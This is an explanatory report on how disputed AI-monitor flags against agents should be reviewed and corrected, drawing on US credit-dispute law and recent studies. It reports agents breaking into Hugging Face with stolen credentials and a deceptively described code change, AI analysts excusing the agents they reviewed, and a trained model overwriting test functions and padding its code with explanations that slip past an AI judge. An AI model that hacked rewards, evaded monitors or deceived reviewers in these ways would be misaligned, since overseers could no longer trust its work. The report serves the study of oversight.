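The party that wants the penalty, usually the company, should have to persuade the reviewer. But the company cannot prove that no manager ever approved a deletion over the phone, so at first it should only have to show that the agent deleted the branches and that the available record contains no permission. The operator must then produce some evidence of the call, such as a calendar entry or a statement from the manager. If it does, the company must persuade the reviewer that the deletion was still unauthorized.

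If the operator had to do all of this alone, it could lose because the company held the only evidence. Consumers can similarly lose under the test in *Ward* when the records have disappeared.

### How sure does the company need to be?

The standard of proof should depend on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability of misbehavior, given all the evidence. If the company acts, the probability that it is making a mistake is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false positive. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × the cost of a miss. Acting has the lower expected cost when:

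(1 − *p*) × cost of a false positive < *p* × cost of a miss

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, the "more likely than not" standard common in civil courts. The harm values below are invented, but they show why a temporary hold and a permanent ban need different standards.

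| Decision | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a miss | Justified when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary hold | 1 | 50 | 1 ÷ 51, or about 2% |
| Permanent ban after the hold | 40 | 10 | 40 ÷ 50, or 80% |

A short hold delays an innocent user, while an agent that is leaking data could do great damage in the same time. By the time the company considers a ban, the hold has stopped the leak and the operator has had time to replace any exposed passwords, so letting a guilty user back in would do less harm than it would have at first. A wrong ban, however, could make an innocent user lose their projects and clients.

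Suppose the probability of misbehavior, given the evidence, is 50%. A hold then has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 25 for doing nothing, so the hold is justified. The same evidence doesn't justify a ban, which has an expected loss of 20, compared with 5 for restoring the account.

A flag on its own will rarely justify a ban. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the monitor with a 5% false positive rate had a precision of 1.9%, slightly too low even for a hold. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, precision was 19%, enough for a hold but far too low for a ban. To raise the probability of misbehavior from 19% to 80%, the company would need new evidence that was about 17 times as likely to appear if the user had misbehaved as if they had not.

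A monitor's suspicion score can replace *p* in the formula only if it matches how often flags with that score are correct. For example, about 80% of flags scored 0.8 should turn out to be correct. The company has to check this on labeled cases similar to its own.

The company also has to keep justifying a hold while it lasts. Once the immediate danger has passed, the harm from a miss falls from 50 to 10, so the threshold for keeping the hold rises from 2% to 9%. If the harm to an innocent user then rises from 1 to 5, for instance because the delay makes them miss a deadline, the threshold rises to 33%.

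The result depends on who estimates the harm from each error. The company may suffer directly from a miss, while the user bears most of the harm from a wrong ban. If the company rated that harm at 10 instead of 40, it would lower its threshold for a ban from 80% to 50%. Publishing its assumptions would at least let operators challenge them.

### What if the evidence is missing?

A rule like the one for unverifiable credit entries would require a company to withdraw any flag it could not support with evidence. Companies usually decide what to log and for how long, so this would give them a reason to keep good records.

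One objection to this rule is that an operator with the only transcript could delete it and then dispute the flag as unverifiable. The outcome should therefore depend on who lost the evidence. If the company lost it, the flag should lapse. If the operator destroyed it after learning of the dispute, the reviewer can count that against the operator. An innocent operator may delete old logs routinely, so the company should promptly say which records to keep.

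Another objection is that mass disputes could overwhelm reviewers, so that correct flags would lapse along with wrong ones. Decisions by default can become common even when volume is not the main cause, as they have in social media disputes. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears these disputes under the DSA, may decide for the user by default if a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), 7,378 of roughly 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, or 72%, were defaults.

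When Appeals Centre Europe could review the content, it overturned 59% of all decisions but only 35% of account suspensions. If the suspensions it overturned by default were similar, about two-thirds of those users won cases they would have lost on the evidence. This estimate is rough because the centre reviewed content in fewer than 150 suspension cases, and platforms may have sent the cases they expected to win.

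Winning by default may not have helped the users much either. The centre's decisions are not binding, so a platform can ignore the request for content, lose the dispute and still keep the account suspended. The centre reports that it hears from frustrated users every week. A default rule needs binding consequences to make companies produce evidence.

Treating the hold and the lasting record separately answers much of both objections. Suppose a flag has a 19% probability of being correct, and the company finds it has lost the transcript. That is above the 9% needed to continue a hold after the immediate danger has passed, but well below the 80% needed for a ban. The company can keep the hold while it looks for other evidence, but it cannot impose a ban or leave the flag on the user's record as proven misbehavior. Filing a thousand disputes would not end the hold sooner, so a user who had misbehaved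 would gain less from flooding the process. Maynard notes that the DSA also lets platforms suspend serial abusers.

The hold must still end, because an indefinite hold would be a ban without proof. In this example, a hold is no longer justified once the harm of the delay to an innocent user exceeds about 2.4, because the threshold then exceeds 19%. The company would then have to restore the account, though it could still require human approval for the agent's riskiest actions.

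## How should a disputed flag be reinvestigated?

A company should reinvestigate a disputed flag using evidence that the monitor lacked and a reviewer who doesn't know what the monitor decided. It can ask the same model to think for longer, ask a different model, ask a person, or replay the agent's logged actions. Replay is best for establishing what happened, but determining whether the agent had permission usually requires new records and often a person.

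### When does a second look add information?

The value of a second review depends largely on how often the reviewer confirms incorrect flags. Suppose half of disputed flags are correct, and the reviewer confirms 95% of those.

| Share of wrong flags the reviewer confirms | Chance that a confirmed flag is correct | Chance that a rejected flag was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 61% | 89% |
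| 10% | 90% | 95% |

In the first row, the reviewer confirms correct and wrong flags equally often, so the decision gives no evidence about whether a flag was correct, however well the reviewer explains it. A lender that checks a disputed payment only against its own faulty record is in nearly the same position. In the second row, a rejection is strong evidence that the flag was wrong, but a confirmation is only weak evidence that it was right.

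### MagicSchool's second look at 140,000 failures

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses AI judges called evaluators to check its chatbot's responses. Each evaluator looks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or excessive praise. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second AI judge re-examined all 140,000 failures flagged in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. The second judge did not confirm 94% of them.

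That figure measures disagreement between two judges, and the second could have been too lenient. But the team also used fixed rules and human judgment to check 4,002 flags on synthetic test cases, and concluded that 99.4% were false.

The team then made three changes to 21 evaluators:

- Most evaluators now judge the same response several times, up to a maximum of five, and raise a flag only if every run finds a failure. The first passing verdict ends the process.
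- The team chose a model for each evaluator separately, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
- It rewrote most of the instructions to reserve a failing verdict for clear and substantial problems. The old instructions on praise treated three complimentary phrases close together as a failure. The new ones require at least five, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching.

On the same test cases, false flags fell from 3,978 to 45 and correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so precision rose from 0.6% to 49%.

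A team can always reduce false positives by flagging less, so MagicSchool also wrote 570 synthetic responses with obvious, severe failures, and people reviewed every one. Before the changes, the evaluators each caught between 73% and 100% of their severe cases. Afterward, each caught all of them. The check also led the team to reject one version of the instructions because it passed a response that answered a student's academic question but ignored signs of distress in the same message.

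This check has limits. Some evaluators had only 12 severe cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. Testing on obvious failures also doesn't show whether the evaluators now miss subtle ones. The team tuned the evaluators on the same test cases it used to measure the 99% reduction, so the reduction may be smaller on new cases.

The study covers education products, not agents, and nobody had disputed the flags. Many of the evaluators read a single response without the user's messages, but an agent monitor has to work out what the user permitted. Five other MagicSchool evaluators were the most similar to an agent monitor because they checked whether a response followed all the instructions in a conversation. Even their best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of the test cases, and the team did not consider them ready to use.

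### Asking the same model again

Repetition alone reduced flags by about 40% for three of MagicSchool's evaluators, when their instructions stayed the same but a flag required three failing verdicts instead of one. Nearly all of the original flags across the test were false, so many of the 60% that remained after all three runs were probably mistakes that the model made every time.

Rerunning the monitor on a disputed flag costs far less than an hour of a skilled reviewer's time, even if it takes five runs. MagicSchool's panels cost little more than a single run on most responses, because most pass the first time. A flagged response has already failed once, so a dispute will often need the full number of runs.

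Longer reasoning can correct errors made in a quick check. Auto mode's second stage withdraws most of the first stage's wrong blocks, but the first stage is designed to be quick. The monitor has already reasoned at length about any block that an operator disputes, so another review of the same kind has fewer errors left to correct.

Longer reasoning can also overturn correct verdicts. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had GPT-4.1 re-examine 441 messages that a smaller model had sorted into three categories for a compliance system. Existing human labels showed which of the smaller model's answers were wrong.

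| How GPT-4.1 judged, without seeing the first answer | Wrong answers corrected (of 222) | Correct answers kept (of 219) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 22% | 76% |
| Step by step | 37% | 68% |

GPT-4.1 was right on 49% of all 441 messages when it answered directly and 52% when it reasoned step by step, compared with 50% for the smaller model that judged them first. GPT-4.1 changed many of the first verdicts, but using its verdicts instead would hardly have improved accuracy. A company that treats any disagreement on review as proof of a mistake would withdraw many correct flags.

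### Asking a different model

A different model can catch mistakes that the first would repeat, but accurate models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check labels for products in online shops. All three studies estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

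effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
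| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading and small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models in the fourth row came from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. If two judges have the same error rate *e*, the chance that the second repeats a mistake by the first is:

*e* + *ρ* × (1 − *e*)

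With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, the second judge would repeat about 60% of the first judge's mistakes, compared with 8% if their errors were unrelated. If monitors of agents share errors to the same degree, a second leading model would confirm most wrong flags, like the reviewer in the second row of the earlier table.

Researchers disagree about whether choosing a model from another company helps. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. Leading and small open models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. But the small models were right 66% of the time, so when one disagreed with a leading model, the small model was usually wrong.

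None of these tests used agent transcripts, and models' errors may overlap to a different degree when a reviewer has to follow hundreds of actions. A company should measure this overlap on its own labeled cases before it counts agreement between two models as confirmation.

### What happened when METR used AI analysts

A different problem arose in an investigation of a real incident, where AI reviewers sided with the agents they were reviewing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the agents' records. They had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the agents in the incident were running on.

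*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also often accepted the view of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that a second AI analyst then suggested the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board". The board was an unauthorized message board where the agents coordinated the attack.

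In a dispute, this bias would lead the reviewer to withdraw correct flags, so a company's planted test cases should include some where the agent gives a plausible excuse.

Hall and Thompson put the cost of the analysis at roughly $400,000 in AI usage. That is around $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, though the total also covered work on 1.2 million file fragments from the message board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so a dispute about a single command should cost far less.

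Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But people could not have done a similar investigation in the six days available. A single disputed flag is usually small enough for a person to check, so a company has less reason to rely on AI alone.

### Asking a person

Anthropic's August study of human approval seems at first to be strong evidence against human review. The company's research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission to run its commands. Once in each session, the text of a request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's monitor blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Of the 116 commands that the monitor missed, the testers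 blocked 6.

The study tests routine approval. The testers didn't know that the researchers were watching for dangerous commands, and each saw a single bad request among ordinary ones. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. A person reviewing a dispute, by contrast, has one case, a specific allegation and a reason to look closely.

The study measured how often people missed a dangerous command, but someone reviewing a disputed flag must also avoid the opposite error of mistaking acceptable conduct for dangerous conduct. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands.

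People seem to review more substantial decisions more carefully. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This difference may be partly because plans need changes more often.

In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026), two people independently examined 150 failed agent runs, using the original instructions, information about the user, the tool rules and the transcript. They confirmed that the task was valid in 148 runs and traced the failure to a specific decision by the agent in 143. This suggests that people can usually reach a definite answer when they have the full record, though it doesn't show that their answers were correct. All the runs had also passed an automated validity check beforehand, so the sample may have left out the hardest cases. The three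 security experts in Jing and colleagues' study agreed on most questions of permission, but they too had all the relevant facts.

Neither study measures how often careful reviewers decide contested flags correctly. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment that a company could adapt to measure this. Expert reviewers have one hour to find errors in a paper written by an AI agent. Some have only the paper and the code, while others can also question an AI audit agent. The same comparison, using planted flags instead of a paper, would show whether AI assistance helps or misleads human reviewers.

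Human reviewers have the same blind spot as the monitor if they aren't given the records it lacked, but they may share fewer errors with each other than models do. On Kohli's questions, the human annotators counted for about 4 to 6 effective votes, while the nine models counted for just over 2. This comparison is biased toward people, because the human annotators' majority answer was treated as correct.

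### Replaying the logged actions

To replay a session, a reviewer restores a copy of the original files and systems, reruns the logged commands and compares the results. This can show what the commands did without relying on anyone's interpretation of the transcript. Kezendirane labeled the episodes of the order task this way.

A company can also rerun the monitoring system to find out what caused the flag. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that flags suspicious cryptocurrency transactions. An AI judge writes a justification for each case, but a fixed rule can also raise a flag by itself. The researchers kept the evidence the same, switched off different combinations of components and measured how the decisions changed. The fixed rule accounted for about 94% of the flags, so a reviewer who read only the AI judge's justifications would usually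 have been checking an explanation for a flag that the rule had raised.

Replay cannot show whether a manager gave permission over the phone. It also depends on the log, which may be incomplete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes how a system can fail after an action takes effect but before the result is recorded. Replaying an action that affects the outside world, such as sending a payment or an email, would repeat it, so the reviewer needs simulated versions of the services involved.

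The reviewer should run the logged commands rather than ask the agent to repeat the task. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) restarts agents from a chosen point in a real coding session to see whether they overstep. Restarting an agent can show what a model tends to do, but a new run is not evidence of what the agent did in the disputed session.

Most of the effort in a replay goes into preparation. Code projects usually keep a history of their files, so restoring an old copy may take minutes. Replay may be impossible for a live database without a backup.

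### Which disputes need a person?

A company should send a dispute to a person when the expected harm from a wrong automatic decision exceeds the cost of the review:

chance that the automatic decision is wrong × cost of a wrong decision > cost of review

This simple version assumes the person will decide correctly. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, apply the same idea to content moderation by training a small model to predict whether an AI moderator's verdict is correct. The small model uses signals such as the probabilities the moderator gave each answer and the moderator's stated confidence. Less certain verdicts go to people.

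In their setting, a human review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error, so by the formula above it would be worthwhile only if the verdict was probably wrong. But if a wrong ban does 50 times as much harm as a review costs, the review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 2%. A person should therefore review nearly every disputed ban, while a model could handle most disputes over flags that are only logged.

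Bachar and colleagues also let the AI moderator answer that the evidence is inconclusive or that the policy is unclear. Cases with missing or ambiguous evidence go to senior reviewers, and gaps in the policy go to the people who maintain it. The same routing would suit disputes over agents, because rereading a transcript cannot settle what an ambiguous rule means.

Disagreement between automatic checks is a less reliable reason to involve a person. Chaughule and colleagues tested a setup that hid the risk scores from the AI judge and sent a case to people when the judge and the fixed rule disagreed, or when the cited regulations did not support a flag. One model then flagged every transaction, so people would have had to review all 80 legitimate ones in the test. It is also unsafe to skip human review because automatic checks agree, since in one of Kohli's tests the nine models were wrong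 on 9% of the questions on which they all agreed.

### One disputed flag, step by step

In this invented case, a monitor flags an agent for deleting 14 branches on a team's server without permission, and the company puts the account on hold. The developer disputes the flag, citing a team policy that lets agents delete any branch merged into the main code more than 90 days ago. The monitor never received the policy. The full procedure is a proposal, although evidence supports several of its steps.

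1. **Freeze the evidence.** The company saves the transcript, the server's log, and the version of the monitor and its instructions that produced the flag. It asks the developer to keep the policy and its edit history. The version matters because monitors change. At MagicSchool, a vendor's update to one evaluator's model cut its pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day, so a later rerun can give a new answer for reasons unrelated to the case.

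2. **State the exact allegation.** The company replaces the label "destructive behavior" with a claim that the reviewer can check: the agent deleted 14 named branches on the shared server, and nothing permitted it. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that automatic labels could be correct under their own rules and still mislead readers about what an agent had done.

3. **Withhold the first verdict.** The reviewer receives two questions, whether the agent deleted the branches and whether anything permitted it, but not the monitor's score or explanation. When Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the smaller model's wrong answers, it corrected 11% of them instead of 22%. When they attached a wrong answer to cases that GPT-4.1 had otherwise judged correctly, it switched to that answer in 10%. Telling it to ignore earlier verdicts helped on this task but not on another,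 so removing them is safer.

Neither the reviewer nor whoever collects the evidence should see the original verdict. Chaughule and colleagues hid the risk scores from their AI judge, but the evidence still partly revealed which cases had scored high, because the AI investigator that gathered it had seen the scores. A human reviewer will also guess that a disputed case was flagged. Mixing in unflagged sessions would make that guess less reliable, though this is only a proposal.

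4. **Gather evidence the monitor lacked.** The reviewer gets the policy from the team's own records and checks that it was in force, and unaltered by the agent, at the time of the deletion. The results from *BenchShield* support the use of records that the agent did not write.

5. **Replay where possible.** The reviewer restores a copy of the project from just before the deletion and runs the logged command. It removes the same 14 branches. The project's history shows that the team had merged 11 of them more than 90 days earlier and had never merged two. For the last one, someone had copied the changes into the main code by hand, so the history contains no merge. Replay has worked in simulated tasks, but using it to settle disputes over real projects is a proposal.

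6. **Decide by a deadline.** The company withdraws the flag for the 11 branches that the policy covers and confirms it for the two that the team had never merged. It records the last branch as unresolved. A limit of five business days seems reasonable while the account is on hold, since the company already has most of the records. This is a proposal, and the 30 days in US credit law offer little guidance because bureaus and lenders need time to exchange information.

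7. **Give reasons.** The company tells the developer which branches the decision covers, quotes the policy and explains why it does not apply to two of them. Someone should check that the quoted rule fits the facts. Chaughule and colleagues gave their AI judges regulations that did not apply to the case. Between 41% and 89% of the resulting flags, depending on the model, quoted one of these regulations as the reason. Every quotation passed an automatic check, because the check confirmed only that the text existed.

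8. **Escalate if unresolved.** The last branch depends on whether "merged" includes changes that someone copied by hand. The log can't answer this, so the case goes to a senior reviewer, who asks the author of the policy what it was meant to cover. Sending unclear rules to the people responsible for them follows the approach of Bachar and colleagues, but its use here is a proposal. The senior reviewer must have the power to change the flag and end the hold, not just recommend it. If the meaning remains unclear, the company has not shown that this deletion was misbehavior and should not count it toward a lasting penalty.

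## How does a wrong flag spread, and what does full correction require?

A wrong flag spreads when someone copies it, acts on it or trains a model on it, and withdrawing the original does not undo any of that. To correct it fully, a company has to find and withdraw every copy, keep the flag from returning, look for other flags with the same cause and repair the monitor. US credit law requires some of these steps but leaves much of the work of finding copies to the consumer.

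### How one mistake reaches many lenders

A card company that wrongly records a payment as late may report it to all three nationwide credit bureaus. Each bureau then includes the error in the reports it sells, and credit scores based on those reports fall. A lender who sees only the score can't tell that one mistaken entry lowered it.

TeleCheck and Certegy, which help shops decide whether to accept a check, keep their own files and also supply data to other reporting companies. According to the FTC's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Efforts to Promote Consumer Report Accuracy and Disputes* (2020), the agency charged both with failing to follow accuracy procedures and with lacking reasonable written policies on the accuracy of the data they supplied. Each paid $3.5 million.

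An accurate record can also do damage if a company attaches it to the wrong person. The FTC alleged that RealPage, which screens tenants, linked some rental applicants to other people's criminal records, and that InfoTrack's reports wrongly suggested that job applicants might be registered sex offenders. In a case like RealPage's, the screening company has to fix the match, because the court's own record is already correct.

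### A record held and a record sent

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) shows that much can depend on where a wrong record is sent. In 2002 TransUnion began selling an alert that checked consumers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so thousands of law-abiding people matched.

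One of them, Sergio Ramirez, tried to buy a car in 2011. The dealer ran a credit check, saw the alert and refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car instead. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the copy it sent him didn't mention the alert. TransUnion told him about the alert in a separate letter, but didn't include the summary of his rights that the law requires.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. The two sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors during a seven-month period. The other 6,332 had alerts in TransUnion's internal files, but nobody had shown that the company sent those alerts out during those months. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 could seek damages over the inaccurate files. It compared an unsent alert to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer.

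TransUnion also argued that its alerts were literally true because they called people only a "potential match". The Court answered that being labeled a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being labeled a terrorist. A wrong flag for "possible data theft" should likewise be treated as nearly as harmful as one for "data theft", because the word "possible" doesn't stop the next reader from acting on the flag.

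Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the people whose reports stayed in the files had suffered harm too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*. The majority's rule settles only who can sue for damages in federal court, not whether a company should correct a wrong record it has not yet sent. The Court also said that people facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may ask a judge to prevent the harm.

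The 6,332 claimants lost partly because they could not show where their reports had been sent. Their claims covered 46 months but the agreed facts covered only seven, so they argued that TransUnion had probably sent out many of their reports in the other months. The Court called this a serious argument but found the evidence too weak. A complete list of recipients could have settled the question.

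The distinction between holding a flag and sending it outside the company is less useful for AI flags, because a company can suspend an account or penalize a model in training over a flag it never shares. A better test is whether any person or system has used the flag to make a decision.

### What credit law requires after a deletion

Deleted entries can return to a credit report because the companies that supply the data keep sending the bureaus updates. If a card company corrects a wrongly reported late payment in the bureau's copy but not in its own database, its next update brings the error back.

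The U.S. Code allows a credit bureau to reinsert a deleted entry only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate. The bureau must then notify the consumer in writing within five business days, name the furnisher and explain the right to add a statement to the file. It must also maintain reasonable procedures to stop deleted entries from reappearing. The certification is a weak safeguard because a furnisher that trusts its own faulty database can certify a wrong entry in good faith.

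The nationwide credit bureaus must run an automated system through which a furnisher can tell the other bureaus that it found an error. But lenders and employers who have already received the wrong report are told of the correction only if the consumer asks the bureau to notify them by name. The bureau's duty extends only to employers who received a report in the past two years and other recipients in the past six months. A lender that refused a loan seven months ago may never learn that its reason was false. The provision also doesn't require anyone who is notified to reconsider their decision.

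The law handles resellers, which repackage the bureaus' reports, more sensibly. A reseller that receives a dispute has five business days to determine whether it caused the error. If it did, it must correct or delete the entry within 20 days of receiving the dispute. If it did not, it must pass the dispute and the consumer's evidence to the bureau that supplied the data. This directs the correction to the source of the error, so that the next report doesn't repeat it.

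### Where a flag on an agent can go

The last column of this table contains inferences, not documented events.

| Route | What is documented | What could plausibly follow from a wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to another agent | Auto mode attaches a security warning to a flagged helper agent's results | The lead agent discards good work or repeats the accusation |
| Halted task | Repeated denials make Codex stop and Claude Code turn to the user | Later statistics count the unfinished task as the agent's failure |
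| Account record | AI companies limit or ban accounts after detecting suspected misuse | A reviewer treats the old flag as a reason to believe a new one |
| Training label | Researchers have penalized or dropped flagged responses in experiments | A released model avoids an acceptable action |
| Published misbehavior rate | Companies and researchers publish counts of flags | Others keep quoting the rate after its authors correct it |
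| Record shared between companies | NIST has proposed a project on identifying agents | One company refuses an agent because of another company's mistake |

A wrong flag spreads most directly through a warning to another agent. When a helper agent finishes its work in Anthropic's auto mode, the monitor reviews everything it did before the results go back to the lead agent. If the monitor flags something, the lead agent still receives the results, with a warning in front of them. This keeps good work from being lost to a false positive, but the lead agent must decide how seriously to take the warning and may mention it in its report to the user.

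A record shared between companies would come closest to a credit file. Reliable agent identities, the subject of NIST's proposed project, would make it easier to attach a flag to the right agent, but also easier for a wrong flag to follow that agent from one company to another. Any shared record would therefore need a way to send corrections to every company that received the flag.

### When copies look like confirmation

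Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a helper agent for leaking data. The lead agent repeats the claim as a warning in its report, another monitor reads the report and flags the session, and the account record now has two flags and a warning. A reviewer may take these for three pieces of evidence, although all three come from the first monitor's judgment.

The difference matters most when misbehavior is rare. Suppose 0.1% of sessions contain misbehavior, and a flag is 20 times as likely in those sessions as in acceptable ones. Before any flag, the odds of misbehavior are 1 to 999. Each independent flag multiplies the odds by 20:

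odds after *n* independent flags = (1 ÷ 999) × 20ⁿ

A copy multiplies them by 1, because it would exist whether or not the original flag was correct.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 20 | 2% |
| Three independent flags | 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 | 89% |
| One flag and two copies of it | 20 | 2% |
| One flag, confirmed by a reviewer that confirms 95% of correct flags and 60% of wrong ones | 20 × 1.58 | 3% |

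A reviewer who mistook the copies for independent flags would think the evidence was strong enough for a permanent ban under the 80% standard suggested earlier. The last row uses the reviewer from the earlier reinvestigation example, whose confirmation adds barely more evidence than a copy. Similarly, three credit reports that show the same late payment are one piece of evidence if the same card company supplied the information for all three.

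Groups of AI agents make this mistake as well. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repetition can work as social reinforcement among agents, and that they may store unverified claims and reuse them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) distinguishes between repeating a false claim and adopting it as a premise. It defines "false consensus" as adoption that stays above a set level for several rounds.

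*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which five agents had to work out where an object ended up after several moves. Each agent had seen only some of the moves. Most of the group found the right place in 72.5% of runs when everyone was honest, but in only 14.2% when one agent with key evidence lied. Other agents kept passing on the lie after the liar had left the discussion. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the groups less likely to agree on the wrong place, but no more likely to find the right one.

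The experiment is only an analogy for a wrong flag. The liar was trying to mislead the group, and the lie replaced true testimony the group could have used. A mistaken monitor isn't trying to mislead anyone, and the evidence against its flag may still be in the log.

Agents don't always use the evidence they have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and its first visible symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and someone then acted on it. In 90% of the failed runs by one system, Magentic-One, the record contained contradicting evidence that the agents never used. A correction that is only logged may also go unused, so the company needs to send it to everyone who relied on the flag.

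### What wrong flags do to a model in training

In one common kind of training, an automatic checker accepts or rejects each of the model's answers. Rejecting a correct answer is the same kind of error as a monitor flagging acceptable work. Researchers in this field call it a false negative because they treat acceptance as the positive result. To avoid confusion, this section calls it a wrong rejection.

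Checkers can reject many correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of those differed from the expected answer only in language, formatting or notation. Another checker rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A model trained with that checker would lose credit mostly on the hardest problems.

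Random wrong rejections do little damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports how well models passed software tests after training with randomly corrupted verdicts. When the checker wrongly accepted 5% of bad answers, raising its wrong rejections from 5% to 50% left the best score at about 0.9 out of 1. When both error rates were 50%, the best score was 0.78. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs, and each score is the run's peak rather than its final score.

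Real monitors make mistakes in patterns that a model can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and eventually did about as well as models trained with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi report that a model learned to answer in Chinese when its checker rejected correct answers in English.

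A model can stop using a formatting mark without getting worse at arithmetic, but an agent could stop doing something useful. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags every upload to the company's own server as a leak, and a developer penalizes those uploads. The agent might learn to leave files where no colleague will find them. This is plausible but untested. Gupta and Joshi, who covered work published up to September 2026, found audits of the checkers used for agents but no training studies.

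Wrong acceptances are more dangerous than wrong flags. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write useless code, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. A developer who loosens a monitor to remove false positives can therefore replace a modest problem with a serious one.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested penalties for flagged work. A small model, Qwen3-4B, could cheat on coding tasks by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned another 0.5. In one condition, a simulated monitor was right 90% of the time, with errors occurring at random.

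The paper estimates that cheating then earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. These numbers fit a penalty of 3 points:

- A cheat earned 3.5 points but lost 3 in nine cases out of ten: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.
- An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time, and the monitor wrongly penalized one in ten: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Wrong flags therefore took away about a fifth of the reward for honest work, but honest work still scored higher than cheating. With a monitor that is right only 70% of the time, the same arithmetic gives 1.4 points for cheating and 0.65 for honest work, so enough errors can make cheating the better choice even if they are random.

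Even so, simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were initially at least as accurate. The model could learn the real monitors' weaknesses. For example, when the monitor was an AI judge, the share of cheating answers that included an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and these explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss the cheating.

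The paper recommends sensitive monitors for training, even if they produce more false positives. That may be good advice for training, but a company that follows it should keep those flags out of account records and published misbehavior rates, where a false positive does a different kind of harm. Strong penalties are also risky. In the harshest setting, where the penalty had double weight and grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers as it learned to evade the monitor.

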